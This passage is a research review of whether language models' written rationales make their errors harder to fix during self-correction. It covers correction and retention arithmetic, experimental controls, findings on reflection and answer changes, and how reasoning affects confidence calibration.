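# Do language models' own rationalizations entrench their errors during self-correction?

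## What would count as a rationalization entrenching an error?

People often ask language models to check their own work, usually after the model has both answered and explained its answer. Researchers have asked whether the explanation interferes with the check. It would entrench an error if it made the model less likely to give up a wrong answer, or more confident in it, than the same model would be without the explanation.

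In *Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked several models to pick a city's latitude from two options. In their sample exchange, the model places Ban Pa Sak, Thailand, at 25.3 degrees rather than 16.8, although no part of Thailand lies that far north. Suppose the model then justifies its answer by saying that Ban Pa Sak is in the mountains near China, where latitudes reach the mid-twenties. When the user asks it to check, it repeats the point about the mountains and answers 25.3 again.

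The explanation is invented for this example. In a real exchange like this one, the explanation may have caused the model to repeat its mistake. But the model may also have no information that points to the right latitude, in which case it might well have answered 25.3 again even if it had written no explanation.

### How a model's reasons become input to its review

A language model writes one token, a word or fragment of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one and adds it to the text. The text the model reads at each step, called its context, includes the user's question and everything the model has already written. In an ordinary chat, only this text carries over from the first answer to the review, so the model reviews its answer with both the question and the sentence about the mountains in its context.

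Actual review prompts make this plain. Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, used one that opens "Please verify your previous solution and correct any errors" and then pastes in the question, the model's full solution and its final answer. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, write the second answer as a random draw that depends on the first:

y₂ ~ p(y | x, y₁)

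Here x is the question and y₁ the first answer. If the first response also includes a rationale r, the model's written reasons for y₁, the model draws its revised answer y from p(y | x, y₁, r). The issue is whether r makes the model more likely to repeat a wrong y₁. Earlier text can have a substantial effect on later errors. In *From Architecture to Output* (2026), replacing a fact that a model had committed to removed about half of the later errors.

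Intrinsic self-correction is revision without outside help. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) gives the model the question, its previous answer and an instruction to reconsider, with no search result, tool output or hint about whether the answer was right. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-step version, in which the model answers and then revises, and a three-step version that adds a written critique in between. Self-refinement is a loop of drafting, criticizing and rewriting, often repeated several times. If the user in the Ban Pa Sak case had replied "that's wrong", the revision would no longer count as intrinsic, because the user would have supplied a fact that the model lacked.

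Rationales can come before the answer or after it. Reasons that come first are part of the context from which the model computes its answer, so they may have helped to produce it. They can also change it. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026), an experiment on affordable housing, asking for a rationale before the answer altered between a fifth and more than a third of the choices studied. Reasons that come afterwards cannot have produced the answer. The sentence about the mountains is of this kind, and it is a rationalization: a rationale that defends an answer without having produced it. (Order is an imperfect guide. The probabilities may already favour one answer overwhelmingly before the first reason appears, and then a rationale written first is a rationalization too.)

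*DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning under changing evidence, shows how much a model's earlier answer can affect its later judgment. Its standard format asks whether a conclusion still holds after an update, and then whether the update weakened the case for it. When the researchers put the second question first, six models answered it less accurately. Much of their apparent understanding had come from fitting the second answer to the first.

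### The arithmetic of a second look

Let *a* be the share of answers that are right before review. The retention rate *k* is the share of those right answers that are still right afterwards. The correction rate *c* is the share of initially wrong answers that are right after review. Then

new accuracy = a·k + (1 − a)·c

This is arithmetic, so it holds exactly for any review of a fixed set of questions. If a = 0.70, k = 0.95 and c = 0.10, a model answering 1,000 questions starts with 700 right answers and 300 wrong ones. During review, it changes 35 right answers to wrong ones and corrects 30 wrong answers. It ends with 695 right, so accuracy falls slightly, from 0.70 to 0.695.

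Accuracy falls because the model has more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair, even though it repairs one wrong answer in ten and spoils only one right answer in twenty. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the break-even condition: review helps only if *c* is greater than (1 − k)·a/(1 − a). In the example, that threshold is 0.117. A model that starts at 95% accuracy with the same retention rate would have to repair 95% of its mistakes just to keep its accuracy unchanged.

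Now let the model review its answers again and again, with *k* and *c* the same in every round. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, show that accuracy then tends to

c / (1 − k + c)

which here is 0.10/0.15, or 0.667. The first three rounds give 0.695, 0.691 and 0.687. The starting accuracy drops out of the limit altogether, so a model that began at 0.50 with these same rates would climb towards 0.667 instead of sinking to it.

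The constant rates are an assumption. Yang and colleagues found the two rates nearly constant for a small Llama model, but they fed only the latest answer into each round. In an ordinary conversation, the earlier drafts and every defence of them stay in the context. If rationales do entrench errors, *c* should fall as the rationales accumulate, and a model with a fixed *c* cannot represent that.

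A falling *c* would not establish entrenchment either, because some questions are harder for the model than others. Suppose the model corrects half of its wrong answers at a rate of 0.20 per round and never corrects the other half. The overall correction rate is 0.10 in the first round. In the second round, it is 0.089 among the original errors that remain, because some of the easier ones have already been corrected. Reitich shows how much the mix of questions can matter on arithmetic problems. Rates pooled over all difficulty levels predicted accuracy after a second model call with an average error of 0.008 when the mix stayed the same and 0.071 when all the weight moved to a single level.

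Accuracy curves do little to distinguish these possibilities. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) reports mostly flat curves after the first round, but a curve is flat whenever repairs and losses balance, whether both are rare or both are common. Totals from a single round can also leave the two rates unclear. Reitich reworks a test by Jie Huang and colleagues in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of intrinsic self-correction. Those totals fit anything from no repairs and eight losses to nine repairs (every error the model had made) and seventeen losses.

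### Why a low correction rate is not enough

A model may have a low correction rate because it is unable to find the right answer, so a low rate alone does not show that something is holding the model to its errors.

Tao and colleagues tested this by telling models that an answer was wrong. The questions had four options, so a model that dropped its old answer and guessed among the rest would be right a third of the time. Only two of the five models clearly beat that figure. GPT-4o matched it, as a model unable to find the right answer would. More surprisingly, Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B were right only about 17% of the time. They must have returned to the answer they had just been told was wrong or chosen another wrong option more often than chance would predict, neither of which requires a rationale.

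The remaining errors may also be hard ones. Li distinguishes between detecting, locating and correcting an error, and proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper mistakes, such as misreading a problem. A low correction rate in a strong model might then reflect the difficulty of its remaining errors more than any tendency to stick to its answers. The evidence for this is thin, because the strongest of Li's three models made only 30 errors and the models themselves sorted the errors into types.

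Another problem with *c* is that it counts both repeated wrong answers and changes from one wrong answer to another, and only the repeated answers look like entrenchment. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a set of materials science problems, 56% of the wrong answers that stayed wrong were the same answer repeated, and 28% had changed to a different wrong answer.

### Entrenchment as a difference between matched conditions

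An error is entrenched, in the sense used from here on, if it becomes harder to correct, or if the model holds it with more confidence, because a rationale for it has been written. The word "because" calls for a comparison. Take the same model, the same question, the same wrong answer and the same request to check, once with the rationale in the context and once without. For revision, the size of the effect is

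entrenchment = c (without the rationale) − c (with the rationale)

If *c* is 0.10 both with and without the rationale, the rationale hasn't entrenched the errors, even though the model repairs few of them. But if *c* falls from 0.25 without the rationale to 0.10 with it, the rationale reduces the number of repairs by 15 per 100 errors.

Experimenters can run this comparison almost perfectly on a language model by deleting the paragraph about the mountains, leaving every other character in place and running the review again. They can't do this with a person who remembers giving the explanation. They should not compare answers that happened to come with reasons against answers that happened to come without them. The housing experiment shows that asking for reasons can change the answer itself, so the two groups may contain different errors.

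The same deletion has to be tried on right answers, because a rationale may protect those too. Suppose that, in the worked example, removing the rationales raises *c* from 0.10 to 0.25 but lowers *k* from 0.95 to 0.88. Accuracy would then be 0.691, slightly below the 0.695 reached with the rationales, so removing them would be a bad idea even though they entrench errors. *AhaPro* (2026) found a similar pattern on picture puzzles. Removing two Qwen models' earlier reasoning made them keep a wrong candidate answer far less often, but they corrected only slightly more answers and made more errors on puzzles they had got right. Tests should therefore count how often the same wrong answer returns as well as how often the right one replaces it.

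### What else could hold the answer in place

Without the right controls, a difference between the two conditions could be due to several things other than the reasons.

A model may repeat an error because it is unable to find the right answer, and this possibility has to be ruled out first. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) uses a baseline called a memoryless redraw, a second answer that ignores the first. If a model gives the wrong answer 25.3 in eight out of ten fresh attempts, it will return to 25.3 in about eight out of ten reviews even if its first answer has no influence, so only persistence beyond that rate needs explaining.

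Even without reasons, the words "My answer is b" may be enough to make a model more likely to choose b again. Kumaran and colleagues isolate this effect by showing the model its first answer in some trials and replacing it with "xx" in others. Their sample exchange contains no reasons, so a difference between those trials comes from the visible choice. They liken the effect to choice-supportive bias, the tendency to favour an option because one has already chosen it.

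A rationale also adds length, and any paragraph that sounds like deliberation might make a model less likely to change its answer, whatever the paragraph argues. Authorship might matter too. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) cites work by Tsui in which models failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's text. The sentence about the mountains might then matter only because it appears in the model's own turn. The last possibility is that the content of the reasons matters, because the false claim about mountains and latitudes supports 25.3. People usually mean this when they say a model talked itself into something.

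One recent design separates most of these. *Position Matters More Than Channel* (Ni, 2026) replays a model's first response in several forms: the full reasoning and answer, the answer alone, the same text quoted as another participant's, and filler of equal length that deliberates without reaching an answer. Another version presents a worked solution for a different wrong option in the model's own voice. Comparing the full response with the answer alone measures the effect of the rationale as a whole, and comparing the model's own text with the quoted text measures the effect of authorship. The filler tests the effect of length alone, but it removes the answer as well as the argument. A cleaner control would keep the answer and add filler, as Huang and Zhang do with a stated verdict.

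Both studies mainly test how models respond to pressure. After the replay, another voice disputes the answer or recommends one, and the experimenters record whether the model gives way. Resisting a challenge differs from failing to spot an error unprompted, but both studies also run every transcript without the outside voice, and those runs come closer to intrinsic self-correction.

If the length of a rationalization alone explained why the model kept its error, the result would still count as entrenchment in the broad sense, because the model produced the extra text by explaining itself. But it would not support the stronger claim that the model was persuaded by the content of its argument.

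### Confidence and revision can part ways

Entrenchment can show up in the model's answer after review or in its confidence, and the two need separate measurements. Kumaran and colleagues measure confidence by the probability the model assigns to the letter of its answer, called the answer-token probability. Others use stated confidence, asking the model to give its confidence as a number. Either measure is useful only so far as it is well calibrated, meaning that answers held with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time.

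Suppose a model gives 25.3 a probability of 0.60 when the context contains only that answer, and 0.90 when it also contains the explanation. If the model always outputs its most probable answer, it gives 25.3 both times, so counting revisions would show no effect. But anyone relying on the model's confidence would be badly misled. Revision rates also depend on how the request is worded. Tao and colleagues found that models revised an earlier film rating far less often when asked to make changes only where they found a specific error, instead of being asked to agree or disagree with the rating. The request therefore has to be worded identically in both conditions.

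*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) proposes a "lock-in" theory, in which a system commits early to a hypothesis. The theory predicts that as the system reasons for longer, its accuracy levels off while its confidence keeps rising. In one example, a model answered "yes" to a syllogism whose correct answer is "no". It gave that answer with a confidence of 1.0 before doing any reasoning, and again with the same confidence after a little reasoning. Because its confidence could not rise any further, any entrenchment in this case could appear only as a failure to revise the answer.

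## How often do models fix their own mistakes when asked to look again?

How often models fix their own mistakes depends heavily on the task. In tests from 2026, five models corrected about half or more of their wrong answers to easy-to-check logic puzzles, but less than a fifth of their wrong answers on an expert exam. On that exam, four of the five also changed more than half of their right answers to wrong ones.

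### History: the disputes of 2023 and 2024

Early results were encouraging. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) had models critique and revise their own output for up to four rounds, with all the earlier drafts and feedback left in the context. Across seven tasks, this raised the scores of GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4 by about 20 percentage points on average. The largest gain came in a dialogue task, where judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply to its original 74.6% of the time.

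On maths word problems, however, no model gained more than 0.2 points. ChatGPT's feedback was "everything looks good" for 94% of the problems, although it had solved only 75% of them. Even if all its complaints were about wrong solutions, it approved at least three quarters of its wrong solutions. Madaan and colleagues suggest that a chain of reasoning that looks consistent can deceive the model. This resembles entrenchment, but they did not show the model the same answers without the reasoning, and an inability to spot the errors would explain the result equally well.

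Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, look for problems in the answer and then answer again. After two rounds, every model was less accurate on every set of questions than it had been at first. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 74.7% on maths problems and from 75.8% to 41.8% on common-sense questions.

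Part of the disagreement came from the use of oracle labels, which are the known correct answers. Some earlier experiments checked each response against these labels and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. The model could then never change a right answer to a wrong one, so its accuracy could not fall. Even random guessing would improve accuracy under that rule. When Huang and colleagues used oracle labels, GPT-3.5's accuracy on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

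Weak first prompts also made review look better than it was. One *Self-Refine* task was to write text using 20 to 30 given concepts. The first prompt did not clearly require all of them, but the feedback step checked for missing ones, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the full instruction in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 covered 81.8% of the concepts on its first attempt and 75.1% after refinement. *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026) tests Self-Refine with generic feedback prompts because task-specific ones can also inflate its results.

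In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research up to May 2024 and found no reliable evidence that prompting alone lets models correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to review, such as questions whose answers divide into parts that the model can check one at a time. They concluded that the main difficulty is producing good feedback.

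Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding mistakes and fixing them separately in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written for tasks such as sorting words alphabetically, and marked the first mistake, if any, in each. GPT-4, the best of the five models tested at finding mistakes, gave the right location (or correctly reported no mistake) only 52.9% of the time. People with no special expertise agreed almost perfectly with one another on the four tasks they marked. When the researchers gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake, it corrected 18% to 44% of its wrong answers, depending on the task, compared with 5% to 22% when they gave it a random location.

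Besides pointing to the mistake, their procedure deleted the wrong step and everything after it, then sampled up to eight replacements to get a different step. The context no longer contained any argument that PaLM 2 had built on the mistake. The runs with random locations also deleted text, so deletion alone does not explain the whole improvement. But the experiment does not show whether PaLM 2 could have repaired the same errors with its faulty reasoning in view.

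### Most reflections confirm the answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before giving a final answer, and they often reach an answer partway through and then keep checking it. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied this in eight reasoning models on five sets of maths problems, with 3,427 chains of thought per model. They used another model to find every point where a chain reached a candidate answer, and they counted the text between two successive candidates as a reflection. People who checked a sample judged 94% of the extractions accurate.

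Over 90% of reflections either kept the same answer or replaced one correct answer with another. For most models, under 2% of reflections changed a wrong answer to a correct one. The text after the first candidate answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

Many of the confirmed answers were right, so these figures do not show entrenchment. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 reflections follow a right answer and 200 follow a wrong one. If the model repairs 18 of the wrong answers, 1.8% of its reflections are repairs, but it corrects 9% of its wrong answers. The models also reflected more on easier problems, which added more confirmations of right answers. The accuracy gains are a better guide to the correction rate. If 75% of a model's first answers are right, a gain of 3.5 points means that it repaired at least 14% of its errors. That is still a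 low rate, but Kang and colleagues did not test reflection without the earlier reasoning, so they could not tell whether that reasoning kept the rate low.

Their method also leaves out corrections that a model makes before it reaches any answer. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) examines checks on intermediate steps and finds that explicit corrections raised the accuracy of those steps from 64% to 84%. If models fix many of their easier mistakes this way, the errors that remain in a first answer will tend to be the harder ones.

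### Repeating the same kind of failure

A model that changes its answer may still make the same kind of mistake. Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis (2025), in *Illusions of reflection*, looked for this by asking eight models to invent or find new questions for the Cognitive Reflection Test without copying any from the existing tests. The test is a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

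Only 23% of the models' first attempts were valid. The models then explained why the failed items had failed, wrote themselves advice and tried again, which raised the share of valid items to 44%. They retried only items that automated judges had already rejected, so this was not purely intrinsic self-correction. As with oracle labels, they could not make a valid item invalid.

Of the retries that failed, 85.4% failed in the same way as before. Chance alone would have produced a figure of 74.7%, because a few kinds of failure were so common. Only the excess of about 11 points suggests that models stick to their original mistakes, and it relies on verdicts from other models. Human graders agreed only moderately with those verdicts.

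One case looks like entrenchment. OpenAI's o4-mini submitted a well-known riddle about lily pads after reasoning, wrongly, that it was not part of the test. On the retry, it gave the same justification and submitted the riddle again. But across all the models, reading their own explanation of what had gone wrong made no reliable difference to how often they repeated the failure. It recurred in 84.4% of failed retries with the explanation and 88.8% without it. Those explanations criticized the failed items, so Weatherhead and colleagues did not test what happens when a model has written a defence of its mistake.

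### Where answers are easy to check

The best recent results come from tasks where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. Stav and colleagues used logic puzzles in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a formula is true. Finding the right values can be very hard, but anyone can check them by substituting them into the formula. They also used multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning. The correction and retention rates below are calculated from the shares of answers they report as changing or staying the same.

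| Model | Puzzles: wrong answers corrected | Puzzles: right answers kept | Exam: wrong answers corrected | Exam: right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 50% | 94% | 10% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74% | 100% | 12% | 23% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 99% | 17% | 37% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 58% | 99% | 19% | 48% |
| Gemini Pro (3 on puzzles, 2.5 on exam) | 100% | 100% | 16% | 73% |

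On the puzzles, the models found and fixed most of their mistakes despite what they had written in their first attempts, and they lost almost no correct answers.

On the exam, accuracy rose slightly for all five models, even though most of them changed the majority of their right answers to wrong ones. This was possible because they had so few right answers to begin with. Claude Haiku 4.5 started with 11% right. After review, it was right on 23% of the questions it had originally answered correctly and 12% of the others. Its second answer depended only weakly on its first, as expected if it was largely guessing both times. Its correction rate was very low, even though it showed little tendency to keep its first answers.

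The difference in results between the two tasks may partly reflect a difference in procedure, because the models revised their puzzle answers directly but wrote a critique before revising their exam answers. Stav and colleagues also compared the subtasks of another reasoning benchmark, using the same procedure for its multiple-choice and open-ended parts. Review helped more on subtasks that two other models had rated as easier to verify, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the rating and the average gain.

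### Detecting, locating and repairing

Some later work supports the view of Tyen and colleagues that finding the error is the hard part. *LLMs cannot spot math errors* (2025) reports that models struggle to identify the first wrong step in students' maths solutions, even when given a correct solution for comparison. The models had not written the solutions they were checking, so attachment to their own reasoning cannot explain this difficulty.

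Repairing mistakes can also be hard. In *ReFlect* (2026), a Llama and a Qwen model received feedback on their reasoning in several forms, including written critiques and the results of running code. The repair step succeeded only 5% to 16% of the time, whichever form the feedback took. In the same experiments, 76% to 98% of wrong answers passed the checking step. That range supposedly includes a checker that knew the right answers, which is hard to explain, so the repair figures are safer to use.

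Li measured detection and correction in the same models and found little connection between them. GPT-3.5 labelled 82% of its wrong maths solutions as incorrect but corrected only 27% of them. Claude 3 Haiku labelled 10% as incorrect but corrected 29%, presumably because solving a problem again can fix an error that the model never identified. The detection figures need some caution because Li tested detection only on wrong solutions, so a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%.

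Li also had the models locate their own errors and gave them these locations as hints. The correction rate fell from 27% to 15% for GPT-3.5 and from 29% to 13% for Claude 3 Haiku. Either the hints were poor or they made the models stick more closely to faulty reasoning, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek's corrections rose from 5 to 8 out of 30.

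DeepSeek was the most accurate of the three models and had the lowest correction rate without hints, which is the basis for Li's idea that stronger models make deeper errors. But DeepSeek repaired five of 30 errors, a rate of 17% with a 95% confidence interval from 6% to 35%, and the rates of both other models fall inside that interval. Li also attributes 44% of DeepSeek's errors to misread problems, 33% to faulty logic and 22% to miscalculations. Those shares can't come from 30 errors, but they match four, three and two errors out of nine.

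A larger comparison does not consistently show stronger models correcting a smaller share of their errors. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measured how often eleven models corrected their wrong answers and kept their right ones. On maths problems, DeepSeek's 7B chat model was right 61% of the time and corrected 6% of its errors, while Llama 3 70B was right 91% of the time and corrected 48%. In comparisons within model families, the stronger model corrected a smaller share of its errors in three out of four cases on maths, but a larger share in three out of four on general-knowledge questions. The errors that better models still make may well be harder ones, but these studies don't establish that.

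### Giving up right answers

Models also abandon right answers. In *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs’ Intrinsic Self-Correction* (2024), Zhang, Qiu and colleagues followed each answer to a yes-or-no question with "Are you sure? Think and answer again." GPT-4o changed 11% of its right answers to wrong ones, GPT-3.5 changed 34% and Llama 3.1 8B changed 59%.

Llama's accuracy fell from 69.6% to 49.2%. Given how many right answers it lost, it must also have corrected about two thirds of its wrong ones. It corrected so many because it switched most of its answers, whether they were right or wrong. GPT-4o was more selective, changing about 29% of its wrong answers and 11% of its right ones. It still lost accuracy because 84% of its answers were initially right.

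Over ten rounds of repeated asking, GPT-3.5 changed its answer more than six times on 81% of the questions. Zhang and colleagues also estimated which answer Llama 3 8B favoured at each layer, and found that "Are you sure?" and "You are wrong" had very similar effects. A neutral-sounding request may therefore act as a hint that the answer is wrong, and some apparent self-correction may be a response to that hint.

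The wording of a review prompt can greatly affect how many errors a model corrects and how many right answers it keeps. Yang and colleagues tried three prompts on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over three sets of questions. When they asked the question again, the model kept 91% of its right answers and corrected 29% of its wrong ones. These figures changed to 68% and 49% with a prompt that urged it to look for errors, and to 96% and 15% with one that stressed confidence. They found it hard to improve both rates at once without further training. Since changing the request was enough to raise the correction rate from 29% to 49%, the model's first response cannot fully explain why those extra errors persisted under the plain request.

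Review can also make more recent models less accurate. In a separate 2026 study, Zhang tested 29 models with public weights. Review lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 tests on yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on maths and 9 of 26 on causal reasoning. When Zhang tried five review instructions on eleven of the models, all five lowered average accuracy on the yes-or-no questions, and stronger encouragement to change answers made the models lose more correct answers than they gained.

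Zhang's largest maths gain shows that weak first attempts are still a problem. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0% after review, even though it changed 19% of its right answers to wrong ones. But the older Llama 3 8B scored 71.0% on the same benchmark at its first attempt in Yang and colleagues' tests. The newer model probably scored far below its ability on the first attempt in Zhang's test, leaving many easy errors for the review to fix.

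In Zhang's records, OLMo 3 7B fixed none of its wrong answers on review and kept all 533 of its right ones. The model explicitly chose to keep its answer in 869 cases, but in another 432 the software kept the first answer by default, so the lack of change was partly due to that default.

Answer format also affects how often models fix their mistakes. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* tests six models on multiple-choice and free-form versions of the same questions, with up to five rounds of review. The models seldom changed their multiple-choice answers, so most wrong ones stayed wrong. They corrected more free-form answers in early rounds, but also changed more right answers to wrong ones in later rounds, perhaps because earlier mistakes were still in the context.

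Models often abandon right answers even after writing out reasons for them, and a theory of entrenchment has to explain this as well as why errors persist. Huang and colleagues prompted models to explain each answer in a maths test, yet Llama 2's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5% over two rounds of review, so it must have abandoned at least 41% of its right answers. A rationale may make any answer harder to change while the request to review makes the model more likely to change it, with the result depending on which effect is stronger. In that case, deleting the rationale should make a model abandon more of its right answers as well as more of its wrong ones. If rationales instead entrench errors in particular, deleting them should mostly affect the wrong answers.

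## Does explaining an answer raise a model's confidence when the answer is wrong?

The answer depends on the measure of confidence. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the probability it assigns to its answer usually rises, even if the answer is wrong. The confidence it reports when asked doesn't consistently rise, and in several studies it became more accurate. Almost all of this evidence concerns reasoning written before the answer, and researchers have hardly tested explanations written afterwards.

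### Three measures of confidence

When an answer is several tokens long, researchers often calculate its answer-token probability by multiplying the tokens' probabilities. Besides answer-token probability and stated confidence, they use agreement, the share of repeated runs of a question that end in the same answer. If seven out of ten runs end in the same answer, agreement is 0.7.

The three measures can differ widely for the same answer. Answer-token probability measures how predictable the next word is, given the text before it. Agreement measures how consistent the answer is from run to run, so a model that makes the same mistake every time has an agreement of 1.0. Stated confidence is also generated text, and it may reflect how people usually write such figures as much as the model's chance of being right.

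Researchers usually measure calibration by sorting answers into bins by confidence, finding the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averaging the gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The result is called the expected calibration error, or calibration error for short.

A model can have a low calibration error even if its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) point out in *CALIBER* that a model would look well calibrated if it reported its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer. Many studies therefore also report the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect. The Brier score, the average squared difference between confidence and the outcome (1 for right,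 0 for wrong), penalizes both poor calibration and failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

### How one rationale can make an answer look certain

A model that reasons before answering could write many different rationales for the same question. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, express its overall probability of giving an answer as an average over all of them:

p(a | q) = Σₑ p(a | e, q) · p(e | q)

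Here q is the question, a the answer and e an explanation. Each explanation is weighted by the probability that the model writes it. But in a single run the model writes only one explanation, so its answer-token probability is p(a | e, q) for that explanation alone.

Suppose a model faces a question with two options. In 60% of runs it writes a rationale that leads to A, and in the other 40% it writes one that leads to B. Either way, it then gives its answer a probability of 0.97 and the other option 0.03. Averaged over the rationales, the probability of A is

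0.60 × 0.97 + 0.40 × 0.03 = 0.594

The model is split about 60 to 40, but it appears 97% confident in every run. If A is right and the model always outputs its more probable answer, its accuracy is 0.60 and its mean confidence is 0.97, so its calibration error is 0.37. Its AUROC is 0.5 because right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

The figure of 0.97 is correct as a prediction of the next letter, but it is not the chance that the answer is right.

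Confidence may also rise for good reasons. Finlay and colleagues distinguish the chance of being right given only the question from the chance given the question, the reasoning and the answer. The second should be higher if, for example, the reasoning includes a successful check. But over many runs of the same question, the average of well-calibrated confidence must equal the share of runs that are right. In the example, the model could be well calibrated with a confidence of 0.90 in half of its runs and 0.30 in the other half, if 90% of the first half and 30% of the second were right. It could not be well calibrated with a confidence of 0.97 in every run, because only 60% of the runs are right.

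Finlay and colleagues trained models to report their confidence both before and after reasoning. They scored the first estimate against the share of sampled answers that were right, and the second against whether the model's answer on that attempt was right. On one set of maths problems, a model with 7 billion parameters had a calibration error 52.5% lower than with the best single-estimate method. So a model can give a reasonably accurate confidence with its own reasoning in the context, at least after training for it.

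The example also shows how a rationale could make errors harder to correct. Suppose someone asks the model to answer again, and it does so at once with its rationale still in view. It will correct only 3% of its wrong answers and keep 97% of its right ones. A fresh attempt, with nothing from the first run in the context, would correct 60% of the wrong answers but keep only 60% of the right ones. Accuracy after the second answer is about 0.60 in both cases, because the hold on right answers is as strong as the hold on wrong ones. (The fresh attempt removes the first answer as well as the rationale, so the difference between 3% and 60% would not measure the effect of the rationale alone.)

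### Answer-token probability rises for wrong answers too

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, gave seven models more than 15,000 questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects. They asked each question in two ways, requesting only the letter of the answer in one and at least three steps of reasoning before the letter in the other. All seven models assigned a higher average probability to the chosen letter after reasoning. The probability rose for both right and wrong answers, but more for wrong ones.

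The larger rise for wrong answers may be partly a ceiling effect. The models were already more confident when they were right, and a probability of 0.95 can rise by only 0.05, while one of 0.60 can rise by up to 0.40.

A better test uses only the questions on which a model chose the same letter with and without reasoning. The model's accuracy on these questions is the same in both conditions, so any change in calibration error must come from a change in confidence.

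| Model | All questions: direct | All questions: after reasoning | Same answer both times: direct | Same answer both times: after reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
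| GPT-4o | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.09 |

Across all questions, calibration error fell for the two GPT models, which also answered more accurately after reasoning. On the questions where the answer stayed the same, it rose for every model, though by only 0.02 for three of them. These questions come close to a test of rationalization because the models gave the same answers without reasoning. The reasoning may therefore have added confidence without being needed to produce the answer.

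A model's confidence can rise even when its reasoning does not support its answer. In one example, a model had to say which of four signs is not a symptom of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It wrote that a slow heartbeat is a symptom, then correctly chose it as the sign that is not. Its probability for that choice was about 10 percentage points higher than when it answered directly. In another example, a wrong answer had a probability of 94% after coherent but mistaken reasoning, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning, so the probability may still help identify errors. Fu and colleagues picked these two cases by hand, and they tested only models from 2024 or earlier on a single benchmark. They compare the overall rise in confidence to research in which people became more confident in an answer by explaining it.

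In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) found a similar rise in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They compared all three measures with and without reasoning, in four models on four sets of questions. For stated confidence, they asked the model whether its answer was correct and compared its probabilities for "yes" and "no". They measured agreement across ten runs of each question.

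Answer-token probability tended to rise after reasoning, even when the answer stayed wrong or changed from right to wrong. Stated confidence and agreement did not rise systematically. Across the 16 combinations of model and question set, reasoning increased calibration error in 13 for answer-token probability, in six for stated confidence, and in none for agreement.

However, agreement was not always better at separating right answers from wrong ones. Welch and colleagues scored this separation on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is chance. The scores below are for Qwen3-VL 8B on two of the question sets.

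| Measure | Visual maths: no reasoning | Visual maths: reasoning | Pet breeds: no reasoning | Pet breeds: reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-token probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.71 | 0.23 |
| Stated confidence | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.26 |

On the maths questions, reasoning made the model more accurate and improved the ranking from two of the three measures. When the task was to name the breed of a cat or dog, reasoning made the model slightly less accurate and all three rankings much worse. Agreement can be a good guide where reasoning helps with the task, but poor reasoning can make it less reliable.

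### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch and colleagues attribute the rise in answer-token probability to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As the reasoning settles on a conclusion, the answer becomes easy to predict from the text, so its probability rises whether or not it is correct. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the model's reasoning converged on 3. The probability of "3" rose during the reasoning and ended higher than it was without any reasoning. On the visual maths questions, the probability of the final answer rose at nearly the same rate whether that answer was right or wrong.

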